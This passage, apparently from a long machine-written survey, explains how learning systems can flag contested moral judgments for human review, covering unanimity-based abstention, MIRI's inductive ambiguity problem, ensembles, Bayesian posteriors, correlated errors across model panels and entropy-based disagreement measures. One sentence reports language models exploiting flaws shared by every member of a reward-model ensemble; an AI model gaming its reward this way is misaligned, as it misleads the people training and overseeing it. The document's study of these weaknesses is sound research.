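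This is less reassuring for moral judgments, because the new cases usually don't come from the same source as the training cases. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their workers disagreed, so hard cases are presumably rarer in their dataset than among the requests a deployed system would receive. The system might therefore abstain much more often than the formula suggests. Its answers would still be provably correct, since the proof doesn't depend on where the cases come from.

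Larger families also weaken the coverage guarantee. Twenty yes-or-no features produce about a million kinds of case, and if the family includes every possible rule, the formula guarantees no coverage until the developer has more than 700,000 labels.

For infinite families of rules, coverage can be zero however many labels there are. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with rules that separate two classes of points with a straight line. Each class lies on its own arc, and the two arcs bulge towards each other. The region where all the consistent lines agree on a class is a polygon with labelled points at its corners. A polygon with its corners on an arc touches the arc only at those corners, so a new point on the arc almost certainly falls outside the polygon, and some consistent line puts it in the wrong class. This arrangement is a deliberate worst case, and coverage grows with more labels when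 the points instead form a limited number of bell-shaped clusters.

### Inductive ambiguity and the tank story

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, presented this as a safety problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed it among eight research areas as "inductive ambiguity identification", a name from an earlier MIRI agenda. The aim is to train a system to detect cases whose classification the training data leave highly uncertain, and to tell its users about them. Taylor and colleagues argue that human values are too complex to write down, so a system will have to learn them from examples and recognise when the examples are not enough for a critical decision. Average accuracy is a poor standard because a single error might be disastrous.

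They illustrate the problem with an old story that is probably untrue. In it, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to measure brightness. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions and suggests that they grew out of a question asked by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin at a conference in the 1960s. The story still works as a thought experiment, and it has the same structure as the diary case, with tank type and brightness in place of consent and harm. If a KWIK learner's family included a rule about tank type and a rule about brightness, the two rules would classify an American tank in sunshine differently, so the learner would request the correct label.

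Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, had already used the story to argue that asking questions might not be enough. In this version, the pictures show either tanks hidden in a forest on sunny days or empty forest on cloudy days. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the system probably learns it first. Many methods for choosing questions look for cases near the boundary of the concept a system has learned, so the system might show its user random pixels of medium brightness. The puzzled user correctly answers "not a tank" every time. The system concludes that a tank picture has to be very bright, and gets no closer to learning what a tank is.

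The same could happen with privacy. Suppose a system has learned the "harm" rule and sends a reviewer cases where disclosures do less and less harm to people who never consented, from a lost job to a week of embarrassment to an awkward afternoon. A reviewer who cares about consent answers "wrong" each time. The system infers that even a trivial harm makes a disclosure wrong, without learning that the reviewer's reason was consent.

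The unanimity principle avoids this only if the family contains the other concept. If it contains rules about tanks as well as brightness, a sunny picture of an empty forest will make them disagree, but if it contains only brightness rules with different cut-offs, the system will ask the questions in Yudkowsky's example and settle on a cut-off. Yudkowsky wants a system to notice that users might have had more than one idea in mind. One suggestion is to block the concept the system has already learned, retrain it, and see whether it finds another concept that fits. In the privacy cases, a model blocked from using harm could still fit every label using consent, which would reveal the ambiguity before anybody submitted the diary.

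Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK learning methods existed only for simple families, such as a small list of rules or linear rules with few dimensions. Later theory offers some hope for larger families. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a system that can consult a mentor in settings where some mistakes are irreparable. They first proved that, in general, any such system must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

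The system can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking about a shrinking share of cases if two conditions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a family that is learnable in the standard sense, and the mentor's advice about one case must be nearly as good for similar cases. The second condition may fail in moral cases. The diary and the shopping list are similar in consent and harm, but few people would apply their verdict on one to the other. Being almost as safe as the mentor also doesn't help if the mentor has bad moral judgment.

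### Why the guarantee fails for moral judgments

The proof assumed that the family contains the true rule. Suppose the reviewer called the diary wrong and the medical history permissible, so that only the "no consent" rule remains. Then a woman agrees to let a website publish her address while a violent former partner is looking for her. Because she has consented, the system approves it without asking the reviewer. But perhaps consent excuses the risk of a lost job and not the risk of murder. No rule in the family can make that distinction, because they all treat harm as either present or absent.

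The system might never detect this mistake. A reviewer's label could show that no remaining rule fits, but the system requests labels only when its remaining rules give different answers, which can't happen once only one rule is left.

In the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor argues that this problem should be expected in general, because the real world is too complicated for its true rule to be among those a system can consider, since "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". Li and colleagues left open the problem of what to do when the true rule is missing. A later version of KWIK learning handles some such cases, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) proved that a system allowed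 to abstain can match the best rule in its family even when none is perfect. This guarantee is much weaker than never being wrong, and the exact method is hard to compute.

Some moral cases may have no true verdict. If the diary case is morally underdetermined, a reviewer who calls the disclosure wrong is making a decision rather than reporting a fact. The method does not distinguish between the two, so in either case it removes the "harm" rule and the "both" rule, and from then on applies the reviewer's decision to every harmless disclosure without consent.

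Raters also contradict one another. If one calls the diary wrong and another calls it permissible, no rule fits both labels, so the consistent set is empty. Khani and colleagues allow for labeling errors by keeping every rule that contradicts no more than a set number of labels. If the system tolerates one error, it takes two matching labels on the diary to remove a rule, because a single label might be the error.

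That works for occasional slips but not for real moral disagreement. Suppose 100 raters judge the diary, 60 call it wrong, 40 call it permissible, and the labels on all other cases are clean and plentiful. If the system tolerates 40 errors, only rules that classify the diary as wrong remain, and the minority's view counts as a mistake. If it tolerates 60, rules on both sides remain and the system keeps asking for a human decision. Whether the system flags a contested case therefore depends on the tolerance the designer chooses, and the designer can't determine the right tolerance from the labels.

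Alternatively, the system could predict what share of raters would call an act wrong. By Li and colleagues' formula, a KWIK learner needs up to 185 ratings of one kind of case to estimate that share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. After that, it stops asking about cases of that kind. If the raters are evenly divided, the models will agree that about half would call the act wrong, and because they agree, the system won't flag the case.

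### A feature that never varied

The hardest failure to notice involves a feature that was the same in every training case. Suppose the reviewer called the original diary permissible, which leaves the "harm" rule and the "both" rule. In a new case, a diary's author made her son promise before she died that he would never publish it. He now wants to publish it, and nobody will be harmed. Both rules make this permissible, so the system approves. Many people would say that he should keep his promise, but the system misses this because no training case involved a promise and no rule in the family covers promises.

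If the designer had included promises as a third feature, the system would have flagged the promised diary for a human to decide. There would be eight kinds of case, and the labels would settle three of them, none involving a promise. Each of the other five could go either way, so 32 rules would be consistent with the labels, and they would split 16 to 16 over the promised diary.

Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of kinds of case, and a system that allows every rule will also ask about irrelevant features, such as whether the publisher is left-handed. Leaving features out is risky too. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) notes that a training set covering every relevant dimension its designers thought of may still omit one, so a safe system has to find new dimensions that might matter and ask about them. Soares also imagines a system, trained on examples of happy and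 suffering people, that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether a happy-looking figure needs to have a brain, the programmers have lost interest. Someone has to judge which features could plausibly matter, and for moral cases that is partly a moral judgment.

Neural networks don't need a list of features from the designer, but they can hide the same problem. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies unanimity to image classifiers by holding fixed the part of the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The method then considers every final layer that fits the labels and whose scores change only gradually between similar lists. Each label therefore settles the answer for every picture whose list is close enough to the labelled picture's. With few labels, this settled a useful share of the pictures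 in two standard test sets. Khosravani notes that the method certifies agreement, and that correctness requires further conditions. A text model might give the two diaries nearly identical lists, because their wording is nearly the same apart from one sentence about a promise. Every permitted final layer would then give them the same verdict.

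## Building a set of models that can disagree

An ensemble can flag the diary only if some members classify publication as wrong and others classify it as permissible. Whether it has both kinds of member depends on how the developer makes them differ. Most developers change only the random seed, but they can also change the training data, alter the weights of a trained model, or combine models from different companies. Each method has drawbacks, and each leaves some disagreements that the ensemble can never show.

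### Different seeds

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the deep ensemble in 2017. It averages the probabilities from several neural networks that differ only in their seeds. Five networks cost about five times as much to train and run as one. Developers can save money by having the networks share all but their last layer, or by keeping several snapshots from a single training run. But Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit the strongest results to methods that reach quite different solutions, as separately trained networks can.

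Different seeds can only reveal rules that training reaches. If 19 out of 20 runs on the privacy cases end with the "harm" rule and one ends with the "no consent" rule, about 77% of five-model ensembles will contain only "harm" models, which will all agree about the diary.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian method would count the "no consent" rule according to its probability, even if training rarely finds it. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed this approach for neural networks in the 1990s. The developer begins with a prior, which gives every possible set of weights a probability before any labels come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that set of weights gives to the labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior. To judge a case, the system averages the answers of all the sets of weights, each in proportion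 to its posterior probability.

Suppose the prior over the four rules for the privacy cases gives 30% to "no consent", 50% to "harm", and 10% each to "either" and "both". All four rules fit the labels perfectly, so the labels don't change these probabilities. Publishing the diary is wrong under "no consent" and "either", so the system puts the probability that it is wrong at 40%.

Real networks have far too many weights for this calculation, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves step by step through possible sets of weights, sampling the more probable ones more often. It matches the posterior more closely but requires a great deal of computation. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights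 of one trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg report that when researchers ran Markov chain Monte Carlo as a reference, the faster approximations often differed from it substantially.

Dropout takes even less computation because it needs only one training run. Developers originally used it to stop networks from memorising their training data, by switching off random units at each training step. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network answers questions, so that repeated passes give different answers. But every variant is the same trained network with different units switched off, so if the network has learned the "harm" rule, most variants will probably judge the diary by harm too.

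A deep ensemble can also approximate a posterior. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) describes how researchers treat the ensemble's members as random draws from the posterior, so that their average answer estimates the Bayesian one. This estimate is inaccurate when training reaches rules in proportions that don't match the posterior. In the example of the 20 runs, a very large ensemble would give a probability of about 5% that the diary is wrong, while the posterior probability is 40%. Members can also disagree for reasons that a posterior leaves out, such as one member's training having gone badly.

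Even an exact posterior would cover only the rules that the network can represent, and it would depend on the prior. Developers set that prior over millions of weights, so nobody can easily tell what it implies about diaries.

### Different samples of the data

Members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same labelled cases, so they can't show how much a verdict depends on a few of them. To test this, the developer can use the bootstrap, which trains each member on its own random sample of the cases. If there are 1,000 labelled cases, the developer draws 1,000 at random for each member, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases appear in a sample several times, and about 37% don't appear in it.

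Suppose only one of the 1,000 training cases is a harmless disclosure without consent, and a rater has labelled it "wrong". About 37% of the samples will leave it out, and models trained on those samples could learn the "harm" rule. The ensemble may then disagree about the diary, which would be a useful warning that the verdict depends on one person's label. But if none of the 1,000 cases separates consent from harm, none of the samples will either.

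Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared how much disagreement comes from seeds and how much from the data. For three classification tasks, they made 25 versions of the training data and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each. For a fourth, with more than a million pictures, they made ten versions and trained ten networks on each. They made the versions by giving each case a random weight rather than leaving cases out, so every network was still trained on all of them.

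Seeds caused more disagreement than the choice of training data on every task. The disagreement due to data was 11% as large as that due to seeds for one set of everyday pictures, 30% for the larger set, 37% for news articles and 66% for skin lesions. The skin lesion task had only 900 training images, which suggests that the choice of data matters more when labels are scarce, though the tasks also differed in other ways. So a developer with a few hundred moral labels should probably vary both the seed and the training data.

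An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the full data, showed 84% to 98% as much disagreement as the seed component of the larger experiment. Jain and Bates use this to explain why deep ensembles work. They prove that the bootstrap measure approaches the Bayesian one with more data, and they find in experiments that deep ensembles capture most of the bootstrap measure. But the proof assumes that enough data would determine a single set of weights. They acknowledge that this is doubtful for neural networks. It is false for the privacy cases, because a million more cases of the same two kinds would fit all four rules equally well.

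They also suggest that a developer who wants less uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. That is sensible for making predictions stable, but in the diary case, training 500 more networks would only give a more precise estimate of how often training produces each rule. A few labels on similar cases could help determine which rule people accept.

### Every model that fits nearly as well

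Ideally, a developer would examine the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose average loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the lowest average loss is 0.10 and the margin is 0.01, the set contains every model with a loss of 0.11 or less. Unlike a deep ensemble, it includes qualifying rules that no training run would find. All four rules in the privacy example belong to the set.

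Researchers can list the whole set for small decision trees and describe it exactly for some linear models. For neural networks they have to sample it, and *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) notes that any sample will understate the true disagreement. The simplest way to sample is to retrain the model with different random seeds and discard the versions that fit too poorly. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* recommends varying the training settings and the data as well, and notes that this is the only approach that works for every type of model.

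A more targeted method starts from one trained network and a single case. It adjusts the weights to push the network's answer on that case towards each possible label, while keeping the overall loss within the margin. In the diary case, it might turn a "harm" model into one that answers "wrong" and still fits every label. The method is slow because it needs a new search for every case. A large network is also so flexible that the search could probably reverse its answer on almost any case, including clear ones, by making an exception for it.

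*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* proposes switching off random units in a trained network and keeping the variants that still fit well enough. In its experiments, this was between 20 and 5,000 times as fast as the alternatives and gave better estimates of disagreement. Checking the fit improves on ordinary dropout, which also counts variants that perform badly. But all the variants still come from one network.

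### Why disagreement can shrink

Kirsch found that better members can make an ensemble worse at measuring disagreement. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that gives the diary a 95% probability of being wrong, and half produce one that gives it 5%. The standard deviation across single models is then 45 percentage points. If each member of the ensemble is instead the average of 16 such models, the members' answers cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. With 64 models in each average, it falls below 6. The members are now all uncertain instead of disagreeing with each other, although nothing about the diary or the labels has changed.

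Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on pictures of animals and vehicles. He grouped them in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in their training data. As the groups grew, the disagreement between groups shrank and became a slightly less reliable sign that a picture was unfamiliar.

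Kirsch found a similar effect when he made the networks themselves wider. He trained ensembles of ten networks at different widths to recognise handwritten digits. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrow ones but disagreed less about clear digits, ambiguous digits and even pictures of clothing. He hypothesises that a wide network works internally like an average of many smaller ones. To test this, he switched off different sets of weights in a single wide network to look for ten smaller networks inside it, and those ten disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. He notes that this fits the hypothesis but does not prove it.

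In the digit experiment, the wider networks disagreed less about everything, but their disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better. A developer who moves to a larger model may therefore be able to keep ranking cases by the same measure, but a threshold chosen for the smaller model could flag far too few of them. Kirsch tested image models and small networks, not large language models, though Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar convergence late in the training of larger language models.

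### A bias that every member shares

Members can also agree because they all make the same mistake. In the grammar experiment by Qin and colleagues, models trained from 50 different seeds could all fail to learn the correct rule. If every run on the privacy cases learned the "harm" rule, adding members would only make the ensemble look more certain.

In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show on simulated data that systematic bias makes an ensemble underestimate epistemic uncertainty, because its members are wrong in the same way, and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty. Dropout and bootstrap ensembles have the same problem, because they also use techniques that push every member towards simpler solutions.

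For moral cases, this means that a bias could make raters seem divided when they agree. Suppose a third of the disclosures in the training data broke a promise, and raters called all of those wrong and all the others permissible. If none of the models learned to take promises into account, they can't distinguish the two groups, so every model gives each disclosure about a 33% chance of being wrong. A developer might conclude that a third of raters object to such disclosures, even though the raters agreed about every case.

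### Training members to differ

Some methods try to prevent this by making the members differ on purpose. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that disagreement between seeds mostly reflects the randomness of training. They instead train each member under a different assumption about how much future cases will differ from the training data. Each member learns only from the cases in each batch that it currently gets most wrong, and the number of cases varies by member. With five members and batches of 128, one member would learn from the hardest 64 cases, the next from the hardest 80, and so on up to all 128.

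Wang and colleagues report that this method beats ordinary deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at choosing which medical cases to leave unanswered, and it needs no extra networks. It should help if the training data contain a few harmless disclosures without consent, since a model that judges by harm would get those wrong and some members would then be trained more heavily on them. It can't help if there are none, because it only changes how much each labelled case counts in training.

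In 2022 Lee and colleagues proposed a more direct method, which trains several models to match the same labels while penalising them for giving similar answers on a separate set of unlabelled cases. If that set includes some diaries, the penalty could push one model towards the "no consent" rule and another towards "harm", even if ordinary training always leads to "harm". A person can then look at where the models differ and label a few cases to choose between them. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion of blocking the first concept a system learns and checking whether another one fits.

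The developer has to collect unlabelled cases of the right kind, which requires some idea of where the ambiguity lies. The models also have to train together, since the penalty for agreement compares their answers, and someone has to choose its strength. The models all learn the same rule if the penalty is too weak, but if it is too strong they disagree even about the shopping list and perhaps about plain theft. Because training rewards disagreement, the method is better at finding rules that nobody had considered than at estimating how doubtful a particular case is.

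### Language models from one source

Few developers can afford to train a large language model from scratch ten times, so they usually fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model with different seeds. The copies all keep what that model learned in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models generalised better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, but neither stopped language models from exploiting flaws that all the members shared.

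Asking one model the same question many times costs even less. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the answers can vary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how far repeated agreement can be trusted, using runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They collected 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. For a smaller model that reasoned step by step, 28% of the consistent answers were wrong.

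Some of the consistency came from the position of the options in the list. In moral cases, swapping the order of "wrong" and "permissible" is an easy way to check for this. Apart from that effect, repeated sampling mainly shows whether a model is close to changing its answer. A model firmly trained into the "harm" rule can call the diary case permissible 50 times out of 50.

Developers can also ask the model to answer as different people, such as a nurse or a retired judge. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares three ways of getting answers to moral dilemmas: asking a model repeatedly, giving it an age and gender, and asking a panel of different models. Role prompts need no more compute than repeated sampling and can draw out views that a plain question would not. In *More Is Not More* (2026), people compared answers written from the viewpoint of a role with answers from a more basic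 persona. They found a broader range of views in the role's answer 38% of the time and in the basic persona's answer 29% of the time. The personas should answer separately, because even a neutral discussion led them to converge on one framing of a question.

All the roles still come from one model, which may portray some people badly. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that persona prompts work better where people's judgments are fairly consistent than where they diverge. This is a problem for flagging contested cases, because those are the cases where people's judgments diverge.

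### Models from different developers

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that using models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope, even though the companies design and train their models separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models also tended to share errors with each other, even across companies. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore produce a panel with little variety.

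Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions such a panel provides. He asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. For a panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r,

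effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6. Using just the best model from each family lowered the number from 2.18 to 1.93. Kohli estimates that similar-sized groups of people would provide between four and six.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference, and step-by-step reasoning made the models slightly more alike. The result also held when the nine models judged which of two replies was better, the task that reward models learn, where they provided 1.99 votes. Models from different companies therefore share errors too, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models within one family.

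Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. All nine models agreed on 319 of Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Agreement was still a useful signal, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs on which the models disagreed. But a system that deferred all of those pairs to humans would have decided only 32% of the 1,000 pairs itself.

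Tests in other fields found the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

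The legal test gives more support for flagging disagreement than for taking a majority vote. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the majority was wrong on 15.7%, so at least one model had the right answer in about nine out of ten of the majority's errors. A rule that deferred every question on which any model dissented would have caught those errors, but it might also have deferred many questions that the majority got right.

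Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing companies may not help much. They consider how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, the rate at which both accept one is

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose two models from one family each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 4.2% of false claims will get past both. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 3.3%. But if the replacement accepts 15% of false claims, the shared errors rise to 4.3% even at the lower correlation.

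The two correlations in this example come from experiments with 15 openly available models. The experiments used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, mixing families made the result slightly worse, raising the rate from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on company names.

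Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without labels. The developer asks two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A developer could similarly ask, in separate prompts, whether publishing the diary is wrong and whether it is permissible. If both models answer yes to both questions, they contradict themselves, and their agreement is unreliable. But two models that consistently apply the same mistaken rule will pass this test.

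Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with an accepted answer. In moral cases, the corresponding danger is that models from every company agree on a verdict many people would reject, so an ensemble of those models would never flag the case.

### Panels with different moral views

In all the methods so far, the members answer the same question, and their disagreement suggests that the data or the training has left the answer open. A developer can instead build a panel whose members are meant to represent different moral views. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, fine-tuned separate copies of a language model on the utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based parts of ETHICS, then combined their scores with equal weight. Such a panel may split over the diary because the utilitarian model detects no harm while the duty-based model detects a broken duty.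 More labels would not end that disagreement, because each model may be applying its theory correctly.

Models can also disagree because of poor training data. Takeshita and colleagues point out that non-specialists labelled the utilitarian examples and rated only the well-being of the person in the sentence. Utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone an action affects. A model trained on those labels might rate selling a dead aunt's diary for a large sum as acceptable because the seller is better off, without accounting for the distress of the aunt's children.

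Training several copies for each theory would help separate the two causes. With five seeds for each of three theories, the developer has 15 models. If the five utilitarian copies all classify the diary as permissible and the five duty-based copies all classify it as wrong, the theories probably conflict, or at least their labels do. If the utilitarian copies disagree with one another, their labels do not determine what that theory implies about the diary.

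The models in the set can also represent groups of people. In work described by TU Delft, Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus used people's choices to sort them into a few classes with different moral preferences. A system then treats the classes as competing moral views. In their transport policy example, it sometimes chose differently from a system with a single set of preferences. Disagreement among such models is evidence that the public is divided, although a small minority may not get its own class.

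To act on a split panel without asking a person, a system has to combine the members' scores, and a theory with larger numbers can dominate the total, as it did for the firefighting robot. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) proposes making each theory's influence proportional to the system's confidence in it, for example by rescaling the scores so that they vary by the same amount under every theory. A flag can avoid this problem by comparing only the verdicts, but then it can't distinguish a mild objection from a severe one.

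Some systems predict which moral theories are relevant to a case. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that spreads each case across consequentialism, virtue ethics and duty-based ethics. An even spread means that the case fits several theories about equally well, but those theories may still recommend the same action. For example, withholding information might prevent harm, follow an institution's rules and protect someone vulnerable. Flagging contested cases would require each theory's verdict.

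| Method | What varies between members | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of examples | Rules that training seldom or never reaches |
| Bayesian approximation | Weights, according to the prior and the fit to the labels | Rules the network can't represent; for cheap versions, often rules far from the one trained network |
| Dropout | Which units of one network are switched off | Rules that network did not learn |
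| Resampled data | Which labelled cases each member sees, or how much they count | Distinctions that no labelled case draws |
| Sample of the Rashomon set | Any weights that fit nearly as well as the best | Rules that the search does not find |
| Training on harder cases | How much each member concentrates on its own errors | Distinctions that no labelled case draws |
| Penalty for agreeing | Answers to a chosen set of unlabelled cases | Ambiguities that don't arise in that set |
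| Fine-tuning seeds | The last stage of training | Errors from the shared pretraining |
| Repeated samples | Random choice of words | Errors the model makes every time |
| Role prompts | The person the model is asked to imitate | Views the model portrays badly |
| Different developers | Design, data and training | Errors common to models from many companies |
| One model per theory or group | The moral view behind the labels | Considerations that all the chosen views leave out |

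## Measuring disagreement and separating it from shared doubt

To flag cases automatically, a developer has to turn an ensemble's answers into numbers. The average answer alone doesn't distinguish disagreement from shared doubt. If two models are almost sure that an act is wrong and two are almost sure that it is permissible, the average probability that the act is wrong is 50%, the same as if all four were undecided.

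### Four models and one act

The simplest measure of disagreement is vote entropy. The developer counts each probability above 50% as a vote for "wrong" and each one below 50% as a vote for "permissible". If a share p of the votes is for "wrong", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 for a unanimous vote, about 0.81 for three votes to one, and 1 for a tie.

Vote entropy ignores how sure each model is. Variance takes that into account: it is the average squared distance between the models' probabilities and their mean. But it is zero whenever the models agree, whether they are all confident or all undecided. To tell those two situations apart, the developer can apply the entropy formula to the probabilities themselves and split the result:

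total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

If we pick one of the four models at random and draw a verdict using its probability, total entropy measures how hard the verdict is to predict without knowing which model we picked. It is the entropy of the models' average probability. Average entropy is the mean of the models' own entropies, and measures how hard the verdict is to predict, on average, once we know the model. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy. If all the models give the same probability, knowing which one we picked doesn't help, and mutual information is zero.

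| Probability of "wrong" from each model | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no votes |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.2025 | 1 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |

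When four models all give a case 0.5, they share the same doubt. They may have learned that people divide over such cases. If so, the reviewer needs a way to decide despite the division. When two models give 0.95 and two give 0.05, they have probably learned different rules, so the reviewer should find out how the rules differ and perhaps label some similar cases. When all four give 0.95, neither measure gives a reason to defer to a human.

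Vote entropy can overstate or understate disagreement. It counts a trivial difference between probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 as a complete split, and it ignores the gap between 0.95 and 0.55. Models that give 0.95 and 0.55 disagree about how doubtful the case is, which *JUCAL* (2026) describes as epistemic uncertainty about the size of the aleatoric uncertainty.

Researchers usually take average entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this interpretation in 2018. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still uses it.

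### What the labels teach a model to express

Whether a contested case produces shared doubt or disagreement depends partly on the labels. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a certain kind of lie wrong. If the developer trains on the full split, the usual training loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "wrong". This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so well-trained models should all end up near 0.6, with an average entropy of about 0.97 bits and almost no mutual information.

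If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss is −log p, which falls as the model's answer p approaches 1, so both measures may be close to zero. On a similar new case, where the majority could have gone either way, some models may answer near 1 and others near 0, and the raters' division would then look like disagreement among models.

When models all answer 50%, the cases may be ambiguous, or the models may be unable to tell clear cases apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns every X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly not. With one label per scan, the data look the same either way. But if two doctors label each scan independently, they will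 disagree on about half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

The same check would work for the disclosures that broke a promise. A model that ignored promises gave every disclosure a 33% chance of being wrong. Two raters would disagree on 44% of the disclosures if raters were divided one to two over each, but they would never disagree if all raters objected only to the broken promises.

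Ahdritz and colleagues train a model to predict how several independent labels for a case will be distributed, then check its predictions against real sets of labels. If the predictions match, the model's average entropy is guaranteed to equal the true disagreement among raters, averaged over all cases that receive the same prediction. Two labels per case are enough for a version of entropy based on squared error. Because the guarantee covers groups of cases, it doesn't establish that any single case is contested.

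In practice, training on the full split may help less than the theory suggests. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained models to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five raters. An ordinary deep ensemble gave answers slightly further from the raters' split when trained on that split (a distance of 0.528) than when trained on majority labels (at most 0.524). Its average entropy for each emotion also correlated less strongly with how much raters disagreed about that emotion (0.29 instead of 0.36). A method that sampled many settings of the weights did better on both measures, but it also gained little or nothing from the full split. Inoshita and Ueno trained only the last layer of each model, which may have kept the models trained on majority labels from becoming very confident.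 Three to five raters also give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide.

### Objections to the split

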